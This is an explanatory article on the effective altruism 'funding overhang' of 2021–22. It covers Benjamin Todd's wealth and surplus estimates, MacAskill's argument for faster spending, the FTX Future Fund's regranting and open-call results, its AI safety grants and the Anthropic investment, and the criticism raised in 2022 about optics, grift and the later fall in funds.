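# The effective altruism "funding overhang" of 2021–22

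## The 2021 claim that money had outgrown people

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to help others as much as possible. In July 2021 Benjamin Todd, who ran the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to the movement's causes. He argued that this money had grown faster than the supply of people able to use it well, and he called the result a "funding overhang". In conversation, people often shortened this to "more money than good projects", which is a stronger claim than Todd made. The $46 billion was wealth, much of it in company shares, that he expected its owners to give away over many years. He estimated that actual donations were about $420 million a year.

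Two groups held most of the wealth. The first was Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy directed most of that giving. It was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and says it has directed more than $4 billion since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The second group was the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, above all Sam Bankman-Fried. He was the movement's most prominent example of "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income.

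Some EA money goes to global health and animal welfare, but Todd located the surplus in longtermist and meta work. Longtermist work aims to improve the long-run future, chiefly by reducing risks from AI and engineered pandemics. Meta work builds the movement itself through recruiting, career advice and fundraising.

### The argument of 2015

Todd had made the case once before, in 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015). He wrote then that a cause has a "talent gap" for a certain kind of worker if one more paid worker of that kind would create much more progress than a donation equal to the worker's salary. By this definition, a cause can lack both money and people, and the relevant measure is the rate at which its leaders would trade one for the other.

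One of Todd's main examples was AI safety, the research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Elon Musk had just given $10 million for research through the Future of Life Institute, and Open Philanthropy had added $1 million, which it thought was enough to fund the remaining high-quality proposals. Todd knew of other wealthy people who wanted to fund researchers but could not find enough good ones. He thought higher salaries would not help much because the skills took years to acquire and few people wanted to acquire them.

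He gave a further reason, which he said was especially uncertain. Donors find it hard to judge from outside whether a researcher in a vague new field is making progress, so they prefer to fund people they trust who share their values. Once those people all have jobs, donors must either stop funding that kind of work or pay far more for others to do it. Funding malaria nets does not have this problem because nets are easy to count.

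Todd also forecast that the imbalance would widen over the next two to five years. Many young people earning to give had barely started to donate, and he expected their giving to rise about tenfold. Open Philanthropy might eventually give away $8 billion but was still granting only tens of millions a year. He saw nothing that would expand the supply of capable workers at a similar speed.

By his own account, the forecast did not hold consistently. Between 2017 and 2019 he thought the number of people might be catching up with the money, because no new donor on the scale of Good Ventures had appeared. Then technology shares and cryptocurrencies soared.

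### The July 2021 estimate

Todd set out the new figures in 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?*, which compared the movement's stock of money with its stock of people. He calculated the total by adding seven line items.

| Donors | Committed, $ billion | Todd's basis |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy | 22.5 | 90% of Moskovitz's $25 billion net worth, as Forbes estimated it |
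| FTX team | 16.5 | Forbes's estimate of $16.2 billion for Bankman-Fried after a July funding round; other founders also meant to give |
| GiveWell donors other than Good Ventures | 3.3 | Present value of $100 million a year |
| Other cryptocurrency donors | 2.0 | A guess, possibly a large underestimate |
| Founders Pledge (entrepreneurs who pledge part of their proceeds) | 0.8 | 25% of $3.1 billion pledged |
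| Giving What We Can (people who pledge part of their income) | 0.5 | $2.3 billion pledged, less 80% for people who drop out |
| Other medium-sized donors | 0.5 | A guess |
| Total | 46.1 | "Could easily be off by $10 billion" |

The first two lines come to $39 billion, or about 85% of the total, so the estimate depended mostly on two fortunes. Todd took 10% off Moskovitz's wealth but showed no such discount for FTX, although Bankman-Fried had spoken of giving away "most" of his money and Todd warned that the price would probably crash if the founders tried to sell a large part of their stakes.

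The smaller items in the estimate are also imprecise. Todd used a 4% discount rate to value future gifts from donors to GiveWell, a charity evaluator whose donors give mainly to global health. At that rate, $100 million a year forever is worth $2.5 billion. Reaching the $3.3 billion figure requires a 3% rate or some growth in giving. The difference is small compared with the $46 billion total, but it supports Todd's description of the figures as "extremely rough" and mostly off the top of his head. He asked readers to treat the article like notes from a podcast.

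He guessed that the total in 2015 was about $10 billion. That makes the growth 4.6-fold, which he gave as 37% a year over five years. Over the six years from 2015 to mid-2021, the same growth is closer to 29% a year. Most of it was recent, and it came from rising asset prices and the creation of FTX.

Todd had calculated the figure of $420 million a year in donations in early 2020, using Open Philanthropy's average grants for 2017 to 2019. About 60% of it came through Open Philanthropy. He estimated that yearly giving had grown by about 21% a year since 2015. He then compared the $420 million with the new figure of $46 billion and concluded that the movement was giving away roughly 1% of its capital annually. At a 2020 gathering of EA leaders, the median answer to how much it should give was 3%. But in early 2020 Todd had believed that longtermist donors were already giving about 3%. Part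 of the apparent slowness came from comparing an old rate of spending with a fortune that had just risen sharply. Open Philanthropy had also deliberately held its grants level since 2017 while it hired staff and reviewed its work. The FTX founders had no foundation yet and were giving only millions a year.

Counting people was harder. The research group Rethink Priorities had estimated from the movement's 2019 survey that it had 6,500 active members, with a 90% range from 4,700 to 10,000, after correcting for people who did not answer. Todd added 14% growth for 2020 to reach 7,400, of whom about 2,600 were highly engaged. He thought there was a reasonable chance that the number had not grown at all that year.

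### How Todd worked out the surplus

To show what he meant by an overhang, Todd offered what he called "semi-made-up numbers". He took the income that the capital could yield for ever and subtracted the cost of employing a fixed share of the movement's members:

surplus per year = (withdrawal rate × capital) − (share employed × members × cost per person)

He assumed that donors would withdraw 2% of their money a year, that EA donors would employ 30% of the people, and that each person would cost $100,000 a year. For 2015, he assumed $10 billion and 2,500 people. Donors would then withdraw $200 million a year and spend $75 million of it employing 750 people, leaving a surplus of $125 million.

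For 2021 he rounded up to $50 billion and 7,500 people. That gave an income of $1 billion a year, and the 2,250 employees cost $225 million, leaving $775 million.

Some of that increase would have happened even if money and people had grown at the same rate. If both had tripled, the surplus would have tripled to $375 million. The other $400 million comes from capital growing fivefold while the number of people tripled. Because a surplus grows even when money and people grow at the same rate, Todd could say that the overhang had been growing in absolute size even in 2020, when he thought the two were growing at about the same pace.

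The estimated surplus depends heavily on the assumed spending rate and cost per person. Todd noted that 2% could be very conservative, because donors content to spend everything over 30 years could spend 3–4% a year. At 4%, the 2021 surplus would be $1,775 million. A higher cost per person shrinks the surplus. At the 2% rate, it falls to $550 million if each person costs $200,000, a plausible figure once offices, computing and support staff are included, and it disappears at about $444,000.

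The calculation's largest simplification is that donors pay only members of the movement. Donors were already spending $420 million a year, nearly twice the wage bill in the example, because much of their money bought malaria nets or paid for the work of people with no tie to EA. Todd accepted the point. He wrote that the money was not wasted, since donors could invest the surplus for later or spend it on academic research, but that the movement would lose especially good opportunities that needed people who shared its outlook.

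He also compared the money with the value of members' remaining working lives. He assumed that a member's labour is worth $50,000 to $500,000 a year and that the average member has 20 working years left. Each member's remaining career is then worth $1–10 million, and those of all 7,400 members are worth $7.4–74 billion. His central estimate was $20 billion, well below the $46 billion of committed capital. He noted that in the wider economy, people's skills are normally worth more than physical capital. But his range is too wide to settle much, and its upper end is well above the committed capital.

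### The limits he set, and his forecast

Todd wrote that an overhang was "less obvious" in global health and, to a lesser extent, in animal welfare. The worked example cannot test this because it combines the money and people from all causes. The following month, he estimated how they were divided between causes in 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), again using very rough figures, but for 2019.

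He repeated the 2015 explanation for the difference between causes. A donor in global health can hire competent people who have never heard of EA. Biosecurity also had an existing profession to draw on. AI safety had no such community when the money arrived, so donors took longer to spend it.

He also warned that FTX might well lose 80% of its worth, either because markets crashed or because a rival exchange took its place. He judged a crash in technology shares and cryptocurrencies fairly likely in the short term, and he advised members who invested their own savings to avoid assets that moved with those of the big donors. With the $46.1 billion in his table and 7,400 members, his formula gives a surplus of $700 million a year. An 80% fall in the FTX entry reduces that to about $436 million, and removing FTX altogether reduces it to $370 million. The planned FTX donations did disappear when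 the company went bankrupt in November 2022, as Fortune (2022) reported. Even without FTX, the formula yields a large surplus because it counts every dollar of Moskovitz's wealth as available for wages in any cause, but an AI safety group that has just lost its funder cannot draw on that wealth.

Todd expected the overhang to last "at least the next five years". He thought it more likely than not that another donor would soon start giving $100 million a year, with perhaps $20 billion to give in all. That would increase the stock of money by about 40%, while membership was growing by about 15% a year. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of another donor on the scale of Good Ventures within five years at 50%. In the longer run, Todd expected membership to catch up with money, because a tenfold increase in members looked easier than a tenfold increase in money, but he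 said this "could easily take 20 years".

### What he told people to do

The practical purpose of the analysis was to inform 80,000 Hours' career advice. Todd thought a shortage of three kinds of people was limiting spending: researchers who could think of new ways to use large sums, founders and managers who could run the resulting projects, and grantmakers who could judge them. He usually valued one more person well suited to such a role as much as an additional donor giving over $3 million a year, and often over $10 million. For junior and supporting roles, his range was $400,000 to $4 million.

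Earning to give had therefore become less valuable at the margin. The success of FTX was "arguably a huge vindication" of the idea, he wrote, but it had also made the next donor's money matter less. He urged people early in their careers to look very seriously at other options first, and people already earning to give to consider whether they could switch. He made exceptions for those with unusually high earnings or no other role that suited them. He also thought medium-sized donors could find small projects that Open Philanthropy would miss.

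In the same article, Todd counted about 40 supporting roles advertised on the 80,000 Hours job board in two months, or perhaps 240 a year, and guessed that about 1,000 early-career members were looking for such work. The movement was turning most of its applicants away even though it was short of people. He argued that the shortage of leaders also limited the number of junior posts, because somebody has to found and manage an organisation before it can hire anyone.

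### The October 2021 talk

In October 2021 Todd took the argument further in a talk at a conference in London, which 80,000 Hours published in transcript as *The growth of effective altruism*. He said a movement with $46 billion could find the most scalable option available and spend quickly. Cash transfers to very poor people, like those made by the charity GiveDirectly, could absorb billions, as could green energy research. Or the movement could hold out for something better, as the large funders were doing.

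They did it by keeping a high funding bar, the lowest expected cost-effectiveness at which they would still make a grant. In global health, Todd put the bar near the level of the Against Malaria Foundation, which he said GiveWell rated 15 times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly. For longtermist work, he could only point to recent grants and say that similar projects had a reasonable chance of being funded.

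The bar is a better measure of the surplus than the amount of unspent money. Todd made this point soon afterwards in *Despite billions of extra funding, small donors can still have a significant impact*, which he wrote for people who had begun to doubt that their donations did any good. He noted that a sensible foundation spends a few per cent of its capital each year, so there will always be billions unspent, and you can infer little from them about what the next dollar can achieve. His figures there were lower than in the talk. Open Philanthropy expected the last dollar that GiveWell directed to do 7–8 times as much good as a cash transfer, down from about 10 times in recent years. That fall of 20–30% is modest compared with the nearly fivefold rise in committed funds. In longtermist work, where he believed the overhang was largest, he only had an impression that the bar had "come down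 a little bit".

To raise spending from $400 million to more than $1 billion a year without lowering the bar, the movement needed bigger projects. On 5 August, Todd had called on Twitter for "megaprojects", meaning projects that could each spend $100 million or more a year. The next day, according to the EA Forum's *Megaprojects*, a member named Nathan Young asked for suggestions on the forum. Todd told the conference that many existing EA organisations, including his own, would struggle to spend more than $10 million effectively. He admitted that he did not know what the megaprojects should be. Ideas in circulation included a worldwide screening programme for new pathogens, a university, and taking over as the main funder of nuclear security work, which the MacArthur Foundation was leaving.

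Todd also took back some of his own terms. He told the audience that talk of "talent constraints" had led people to think jobs were easy to get, and that talk of a funding overhang "makes it sound like it's easy to get funding", but neither was easy to get. There was a lot of money for anyone who could meet funders' bar, but a new charity might have to aim ten times higher than that, because funders would expect its early estimates to shrink.

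## Fast grantmaking in 2022 and the FTX Future Fund

Todd had worried that the movement was giving away too little of its growing capital. In May 2022 William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded the movement, made a full argument for spending faster. He had been on the four-person team of the FTX Future Fund, a new foundation that gave away the FTX founders' money, since February.

### The case for spending faster

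MacAskill began with the income that the movement's capital could yield. If donors gave away only the return on their money, at 5% a year after inflation, they would have to give about $2 billion annually. He expected them to give roughly half that in 2022. He supposed that the Future Fund would manage $300 million, which would be a rapid start for a new foundation but still $1.2 billion less than the return on the fortunes of two FTX founders, Bankman-Fried and Gary Wang. He put those fortunes at $24 billion and $5.9 billion, and the shortfall follows from them:

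5% × ($24bn + $5.9bn) − $0.3bn ≈ $1.2bn

MacAskill had more sympathy than most of his colleagues for saving money and giving it later, but he still thought giving should rise a great deal. Each extra grant in a given year tends to do less good than the one before, so even a patient donor should give something every year. Building the capacity to spend would also keep options open, since donors could decline to use it. The movement could also spend money on recruiting, which he thought had paid off very well. He estimated that about $200 million of spending had produced more than $30 billion of potential donations, a return of 150 to 1.

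He thought the movement could fail either by doing harm, for instance by funding bad projects or spoiling its own culture, or by leaving most of the money unused. He thought the second was more likely, because running large organisations is hard and often dull, and people are criticised for making mistakes but not for failing to found an organisation. He pointed to the Gates Foundation, which gave away about $6 billion a year, more than any other foundation but less than half of a 5% return on the assets he counted for it.

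He therefore thought the new wealth made frugality less important for grantmakers and staff time more important. In his view, funding a small project to see whether it worked made more sense than doing long desk research on it. He gave an example with invented numbers. A funder makes 100 grants of $100,000, and 99 of them achieve nothing. The other uncovers a project that can absorb $100 million and is 20% more cost-effective than the funder's marginal grant. Moving $100 million to that project adds as much good as another $20 million of marginal grants would, and the 100 grants cost $10 million in total.

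The example works only for a funder with a lot of money left to grant. If the project could absorb just $50 million, the gain would be $10 million, which would only cover the cost of the search. This dependence on unspent money is the main link between a belief in an overhang and a willingness to make quick, speculative grants.

Most of MacAskill's arithmetic depended on the price of FTX. The two founders' wealth supplied about $1.5 billion of the $2 billion annual return. After the 80% fall that Todd had warned of, a 5% return on their fortunes would be about $300 million, the amount MacAskill supposed the Future Fund would give, and the shortfall would disappear. The 150-to-1 return depended just as much on that price, since the $30 billion nearly matches the founders' combined net worth, which they had not yet given. MacAskill conceded that the ratio might be lower for anyone who doubted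 that the movement could repeat FTX's success, but he thought it should still be much higher than 10 to 1.

He also wrote that total funding could shrink considerably, especially if FTX crashed. But he wanted the movement to prepare above all for having more money, because its choices would matter most then. That argument leaves out the harm done if the movement expands and the money doesn't arrive.

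### The launch

The FTX Future Fund opened on 28 February 2022. Bankman-Fried provided most of the money, and his colleagues Wang, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh made major contributions. Nick Beckstead, a former Open Philanthropy grantmaker, ran it with Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and MacAskill. In its announcement, the fund promised to distribute at least $100 million that year and said it could in principle distribute up to $1 billion.

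The Future Fund's main goal for 2022 was to run "bold and decisive tests of highly scalable funding models". It especially wanted projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year, much like Todd's "megaprojects". It had no specialist staff for any of its subject areas. The team said it did not know how many good ideas it would find by looking deeper into each area, and wanted to explore before choosing where to specialise.

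The FTX Future Fund team first tested two ways of having outsiders find projects: an open call for applications, and regranting, in which selected individuals received budgets from which to recommend grants. It also planned prizes and a search for founders, but by June it had only drafted some prizes and begun recruiting for one start-up. Its staff also made their own grants in the usual way. The fund published its first results on 30 June, with figures that include some investments in companies.

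| Method | All grants | Total, $ million | AI grants | AI total, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | 31 | 60 | 11 |
| Open call | 69 | 26 | 15 | 5 |
| Staff-led | 25 | 73 | 1 | 5 |
| All methods | 262 | 132 | 76 | 20 |

The dollar columns do not add up exactly because the fund rounded its figures. Its $132 million in four months is equivalent to about $400 million a year, nearly as much as Todd had estimated for the whole movement. The fund does not seem to have kept up that pace. In June it expected to make another $25 million of grants soon, which would have brought the total to $157 million. *Why Sam Bankman-Fried’s FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research* (Kahn, 2022) put the fund's pledges at $160 million in November, although that figure may have been a couple of months old.

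### How the three methods worked

The FTX Future Fund's regranting programme began with about 20 regrantors in February and grew to more than 100 in April. Their budgets ranged from $100,000 to a few million dollars, and the fund set aside over $100 million in total. More than 50 other people could recommend grants but had no budget. Under the rules the fund published at launch, a regrantor's budget expired after six months. The fund was less likely to approve grants to organisations that EA donors already supported, because it mainly wanted to pay for new things.

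Regrantors found recipients and judged their work. The fund's staff then checked each recommendation, mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the EA community, and usually approved it within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors based on the number and quality of their grants, and part of the payment depended on whether the fund later backed the same projects itself. In one case, a regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by a law student, Braden Leach, and recommended $175,000 for him to work on biosecurity. The fund approved it within 24 hours, in time for Leach to turn down a law firm.

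By mid-June, regrantors had made 168 grants worth $31 million. Eleven large grants accounted for $23 million, while the 110 grants below $50,000 totaled $2 million. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants, even though their budgets would expire. That fits the view that ideas were scarcer than money, but regrantors worked part-time, and some may have been too busy to make grants.

The fund liked this method best. It thought it would not have heard of most of these projects otherwise, and that they were about as good as its other grants. The programme also took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call. But the staff were judging people's plans and past records, and they wrote that it was too early to tell whether the new projects and people would turn out well.

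The open call ran for three weeks and drew over 1,700 applications. The fund decided on most of them within about two weeks and accepted 69, or 4%. It had hoped to attract capable founders from outside the movement, such as technology entrepreneurs who had read about existential risk. But most of the applications it found interesting came from people already in EA or working on its chosen problems. A commenter on the EA Forum replied that three weeks was too short for a busy outsider to work out a proposal, so the open call may be weak evidence of how many such founders exist.

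The call also failed to produce the large projects the fund wanted. Some applicants asked for tens or hundreds of millions of dollars at once, but the staff wanted projects that would start small and grow once they had shown results. Reviewing took about twice as long as the staff had hoped. They thought the call had gone "somewhat worse than expected". They still considered it a reasonable use of time and money, but had no plans to repeat it in the following months.

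The 25 staff-led grants took $73 million, or 55% of the total. They included $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which made its own grants; about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which ran conferences and supported student groups; and a $10 million investment in a company developing a Covid-19 vaccine. The fund said that, as it had expected, these grants were good but hard to scale up, and other donors would have funded most of the best ones anyway. It therefore learned less about how to give on a larger scale from these grants than from its other methods.

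### The grants for AI

AI accounted for 29% of the fund's grants but only 15% of its money. The fund gave more to EA community work ($34 million) and to biorisk and recovery from catastrophe ($30 million) than to AI. The average AI grant was about $260,000, compared with about $600,000 for everything else. AI made up roughly a third of the regranted money but only 7% of the staff-led money, so outside individuals chose much of the fund's AI portfolio.

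The $5 million grant to Ought made up almost half of the AI regrants by value. Ought was building Elicit, a research assistant based on language models. The fund saw this as safety research because Ought wanted people to supervise the steps of an AI system's reasoning as well as its final answers. Through the open call, the fund gave Cornell University $1.5 million for the mathematician Lionel Levine to work with students and collaborators on the theory of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

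Other grants paid to train newcomers or to interest established researchers in the subject. The ML Safety Scholars Program received up to $490,000 to teach machine learning and safety to as many as 100 students for nine weeks, or about $4,900 a student. A contest at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, received $50,000 for prizes for detecting hidden changes in a neural network's behaviour. Thomas Kwa received $37,500 for three months of safety research. More than 20 university students received $3,000 to $20,000 each for a summer of study or research, mostly on AI safety. The fund was trying to relieve the shortage of skilled people that Todd had described, but these grants were very small compared with the sums he thought were waiting to be spent.

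The fund had given about $32 million to AI safety by August 2022, according to a later count from public grant databases. Within six months, it had given about as much as two smaller funders combined had given over several years. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money, seems to have given at most $23 million to AI safety from 2019 to 2022. The Long-Term Future Fund, which typically makes grants of about $25,000, seems to have given around $6 million from 2017 to 2022.

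Open Philanthropy was still the largest funder. Its total grants rose from about $400 million in 2021 to over $650 million in 2022, according to Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*. Over its history, about 12% of its money has gone to AI safety, which would imply about $48 million in 2021 and $78 million in 2022. The true amounts could differ a lot because it often pays for several years at once. In 2021, for example, it gave an AI research centre in Berkeley $11 million to cover five years. Its grant to the Center for AI Safety in 2022 was $5.16 million (Open Philanthropy, *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*, 2022), slightly more than the Future Fund's entire AI spending through its open call.

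### The investment in Anthropic

The largest sum that FTX's leaders put into AI was an investment in Anthropic, an AI company that former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. Anthropic announced on 29 April 2022 that it had raised $580 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022). It said that Bankman-Fried led the round and listed Ellison, Singh and Tallinn among the other investors. It planned to spend the money on large-scale computing infrastructure for studying and improving the safety of AI models.

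The investors received shares that they could later sell, possibly at a profit, so this money does not belong in a total of charitable giving. It is also separate from the Future Fund's $20 million for AI, though the two are easy to confuse because both came from the same donors and related to AI safety. In December 2022, *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* reported a New York Times count of more than $530 million that FTX had given or promised to over 70 AI organisations. Anthropic accounted for $500 million of it, and the Future Fund had earmarked $30 million for AI safety, so calling the whole sum AI safety grants overstates those grants more than seventeenfold.

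The investment also complicates the idea that AI safety could not absorb more money. Anthropic raised roughly $14.5 million for each of its about 40 employees, whereas Todd's worked example assumed a cost of $100,000 a person. MacAskill wrote that computing power for the most safety-conscious AI companies could easily use up all the movement's money. Whether such a company had room for donors' money therefore depended on whether the donors thought building advanced AI was a good way to make it safe. The shortage Todd described was in research groups and charities, where the main cost is people.

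### What set the pace

Bankman-Fried was earning to give, so he would probably have started a large foundation even if nobody had spoken of an overhang. By June, the Future Fund had distributed $132 million, about 0.4% of his and Wang's combined wealth. MacAskill published his argument after the open call had closed, so the post itself cannot explain the launch, though he may have made the same case to his colleagues earlier. The staff-led grants, which accounted for most of the money, resembled those Beckstead had made at Open Philanthropy.

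The belief in a surplus is easier to see in the fund's methods. When the fund launched, a commenter on the EA Forum asked what it would add, given that Open Philanthropy already seemed to have more money than projects in the same areas. Beckstead didn't dispute this. He replied that the two funders had very similar views, and that he hoped the open call, regranting and prizes would launch projects that would not otherwise have happened. He also agreed that more grantmaking capacity would probably help. The Future Fund's staff did some topping up of existing organisations' budgets, as a funder might if it thought money was the main shortage, but they steered regrantors away from doing so.

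Open Philanthropy provides a partial test because it had no new fortune to spend. Its assets lost almost half their value during 2022, yet its grants grew by more than 60%. Berger explained that the number and size of good opportunities had been the main limit on its longtermist spending, and that those fields had since matured enough to use more. This supports Todd's diagnosis for the years before 2022 and suggests that spending did not simply follow donors' wealth. Wealth still mattered, though, because after its assets fell, Open Philanthropy gave GiveWell's recommended charities $350 million instead of the planned $500 million.

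The speed of the Future Fund's decisions is weaker evidence because the team had other reasons to move quickly. Applicants such as Leach had competing offers, and the staff thought that quick and easy funding would make their experiments more conclusive. Speed also doesn't show that the fund had lowered its standards. The staff estimated that they would probably have made about 80% of the regrants by value even without deferring to the regrantor. The remainder comes to about $6 million, less than 5% of everything the fund had given. The staff were judging their own recent decisions, but if their estimate is roughly right, delegation mostly changed who found the projects. The new donor explains most of the increase in money, and the belief in an overhang explains much of how the fund tried to distribute it.

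### Who could get a grant

The open call's 4% acceptance rate is hard to reconcile with the idea that anyone could get money in 2022. First reviewers gave about 20% of applications a score of at least 6 out of 10, which meant they deserved fairly close consideration, and the fund accepted only 18% of those. By comparison, the Long-Term Future Fund accepted 19% of proposals in one 2021 round and 54% in another.

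The low acceptance rate partly reflects how widely the fund advertised. A large majority of applicants proposed work that had little to do with its goals, and staff could reject them quickly. The fund said proposals focused on its priorities had a much better chance, but it did not publish an acceptance rate for them.

Regranting was a separate route to funding, and the fund published no acceptance rate for it either. The fund did say that its checks had found few recommendations that looked harmful or inappropriate. It also kept the list of regrantors private, and forum members thought this was partly to keep applicants from overwhelming them. A student who knew a regrantor could receive a few thousand dollars within days, but someone without contacts in the movement could not easily find one, and no other application route was open after the open call closed in March.

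## Objections raised in 2022 before the money was lost

By the spring of 2022, members of the movement were openly worried about what easy money was doing to it. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* (jenn, 2025) lists at least six popular EA Forum posts on the subject from March to May of that year, the last of them published more than five months before FTX went bankrupt.

### How the spending looked

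In *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics* (April 2022), George Rosenfeld wrote that a few years earlier, members had felt uneasy about eating in expensive restaurants because of what the money could do if they gave it away. Now student groups held weekly restaurant dinners and free retreats, and the movement paid for transatlantic flights to its conferences. He thought most of this spending was probably worth the cost, but he defended it more often than he answered the usual objections to EA, and some of the doubters were committed members. He also reported that people were confused to hear that EA had more money than it could spend well while malaria persisted.

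Rosenfeld also worried about how money affected people's reasoning. Joining had once meant giving up money and some social standing, so most of those who joined had thought hard about it. In 2022 a first-year student who started a longtermist group could expect pay, flights and free trips. Rosenfeld had met several organisers who were not convinced by longtermism but pursued it for the money. Longtermist work had the most funding and the weakest feedback on whether it was succeeding, so mistakes would be hard to notice. He wanted student groups to publish rough cost-benefit estimates for their retreats, and funders to make clear that grants did not depend on agreeing with them.

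An organiser of Harvard's EA group replied with survey data. After a free spring retreat, the group had asked how uncomfortable the spending made people, on a scale of 1 to 10. The 18 answers averaged 3.1, and the most common was 1. One person answered 9 but may have read the scale backwards. Nobody suggested spending less next time. The organiser admitted that the respondents had all accepted a free trip. The survey therefore missed the people Rosenfeld was worried about, those whom such trips would put off. It also didn't test whether the hosts' generosity had made anyone more willing to agree with them.

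Other commenters thought frugality had also put people off. One had doubted members' commitment to their ideals because they hesitated to pay for things that were clearly worth the money. Another, who hired staff, heard more candidates ask why salaries were not far above market rates than why they were so high.

### Applicants who only wanted the money

*The vultures are circling* (2022), a forum post by CitizenTen also published in April, reported that people online were advising each other to feign interest in a cause to get a grant. CitizenTen had heard of chat groups devoted to gaming the applications, and pointed to a fellowship that offered $50,000 with no conditions. When readers asked for evidence, CitizenTen conceded that it was hearsay and anecdote, and that the practice was "not yet very common at all". CitizenTen also opposed remedies such as stricter funding or fewer grants to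 young people, arguing that a willingness to take risks distinguished EA funders from other institutions.

In May 2022, Ben Kuhn argued in *The biggest risk of free-spending EA is not optics or epistemics* that grift was the greater danger. He thought the movement could bear losing half its effectiveness if grifters merely took half the money, because the best projects do so much more good than ordinary ones. But grifters, he argued, also want power. They do best when nobody can tell who is doing useful work, so they obstruct the flow of information and favour each other, and honest people leave. Kuhn expected that without countermeasures, grift would end up close to 100%. He based this on large companies, where he thought managers who put their own promotion first tend to displace those who care about the company's goals.

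His evidence from EA itself was thin. He had heard second-hand that saying the right words was enough to get funding, and he had met one well-funded person who admitted that their project hardly fitted the donor's aims. One commenter doubted that grifters could get much money. They might win a first grant, but funders would want results before giving more, and the big funders were still turning down many committed members. Another commenter worried less about fraud than about influence going to the members who were best at courting the right people. The low acceptance rate in the Future Fund's open call supports the first commenter's view, while its private list of regrantors partly supports the second's.

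Rosenfeld, CitizenTen and Kuhn all looked for bad conduct among the people who received the money, and none considered whether a donor might be dishonest.

### MacAskill's safeguards and the cost of caution

MacAskill's *EA and the current funding situation* (2022), which made the case for spending faster, also responded to the earlier criticism. He thought most of the episodes that drew criticism were "unforced errors" that members could avoid by not joking about money and by keeping luxury off university campuses. To protect people's judgement, he wanted more research that challenged the movement's own views and more independent funders, so that someone with an unpopular idea could try several. He also wanted weak projects to close, and praised No Lean Season, a development charity that shut down and published its reasons after a trial found less benefit than it had hoped for.

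For projects that might do harm, MacAskill relied on consultation. If any one of several people can go ahead with a project, the most optimistic of them decides whether it happens. Effective altruists call this the "unilateralist's curse", and the usual remedy is to follow the majority. But MacAskill thought they had often overcorrected and let a single strong objection stop a plan, so that the most pessimistic person decided. He called this the "bureaucrat's curse".

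He put a number on the cost of caution in recruiting. Suppose an introductory retreat costs $200 a person. It pays for itself if it has more than a 1 in 500,000 chance of leading that person to earn and donate $100 million:

$200 ÷ $100,000,000 = 1/500,000

MacAskill thought the true chance was orders of magnitude higher. But a threshold that low would justify almost any retreat, and the calculation leaves out people whom lavish spending drives away. He did warn that excessive spending could become counterproductive, but he did not estimate how much the loss of those people would offset the gain.

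### Markets fall and GiveWell runs short

Meanwhile the surplus was shrinking. In May MacAskill wrote that GiveWell would still have more money than it could use even if it lowered its bar from eight times the cost-effectiveness of cash transfers to five. By July GiveWell (2022) expected to find up to about $750 million of grants at least six times as cost-effective as cash transfers, but to receive only $500–600 million.

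Part of the change was good news, since GiveWell's researchers were finding more grants to fund than in the previous year, when they had found only about $500 million, most of them at least eight times as cost-effective as cash transfers. The rest came from falling markets. Open Philanthropy's $150 million cut accounted for 60–100% of the $150–250 million shortfall, and other donors were also likely to give less.

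Readers disagreed about whether the movement should have guarded against a fall in its donors' wealth. One argued that EA donors can reasonably take more investment risk than most people, so their wealth will rise and fall more with the market. Another wanted the movement to spend more on persuading the general public to donate, because gifts from ordinary incomes depend less on share prices.

Estimates of total wealth changed more slowly. Ugarte, in *Dissecting EA’s Balance Sheet*, revised some of Todd's entries in mid-2022 but still thought the $46.1 billion total was "in the ballpark".

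### Todd gives up the term

People now asked Todd where the overhang had gone. He had said in October 2021 that the phrase made funding sound easy to get, and in July 2022 he proposed dropping it. "Overhang" implies that there is a correct amount of money and the movement has more. He thought more money always had some use, but with diminishing returns.

He wanted people to talk about the funding bar instead. If donors ranked every opportunity that the movement will meet over the coming decades by how much good it does per dollar, and funded them from the top down until the money ran out, the last grant they could afford would set the bar. The bar falls when a new fortune arrives, and rises when markets crash or when people find better projects that displace the weakest ones.

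| Year | GiveWell's marginal charity, as a multiple of cash transfers | Longtermist work, in arbitrary units |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 10 | 10 |
| 2021 | 7 | 2 |
| Mid-2022 | 8 | 3 |

Todd's figures for GiveWell were estimates, while those for longtermist work only illustrated his impression that the bar had swung more there. He thought a twofold change in the bar would rarely alter anyone's plans, because the other uncertainties are so large, but a fivefold or tenfold change could. By that standard, the fall in the longtermist bar from 2015 to 2021 was just large enough to matter, unlike the fall in the global health bar or the partial recovery in 2022.

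The bar is hard to measure, and estimates of it differed. GiveWell put its own bar at 6 and expected to raise it to about 10, its 2015 level, while Todd had it rising only from 7 to 8. He had said in late 2021 that the bar for longtermist work had come down "a little bit", which is hard to reconcile with a fivefold fall, even allowing for a different starting date.

### Cotton-Barratt's defence

Owen Cotton-Barratt, in *What I mean by "funding overhang"* (2022), replied that the term described something real. He pictured a flow of people who want to do projects, a flow of money to support projects, and a process that matches the two. Where qualified people far outnumber the paid places, as in much of academia, extra money easily creates jobs. In a funding overhang, most of the money that arrives in a given year is not matched with anyone. Extra money then hardly changes how many people have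 jobs, but an additional capable person can usually find funding without displacing anyone. He thought longtermist work was in this state and would be for some time, though probably not forever.

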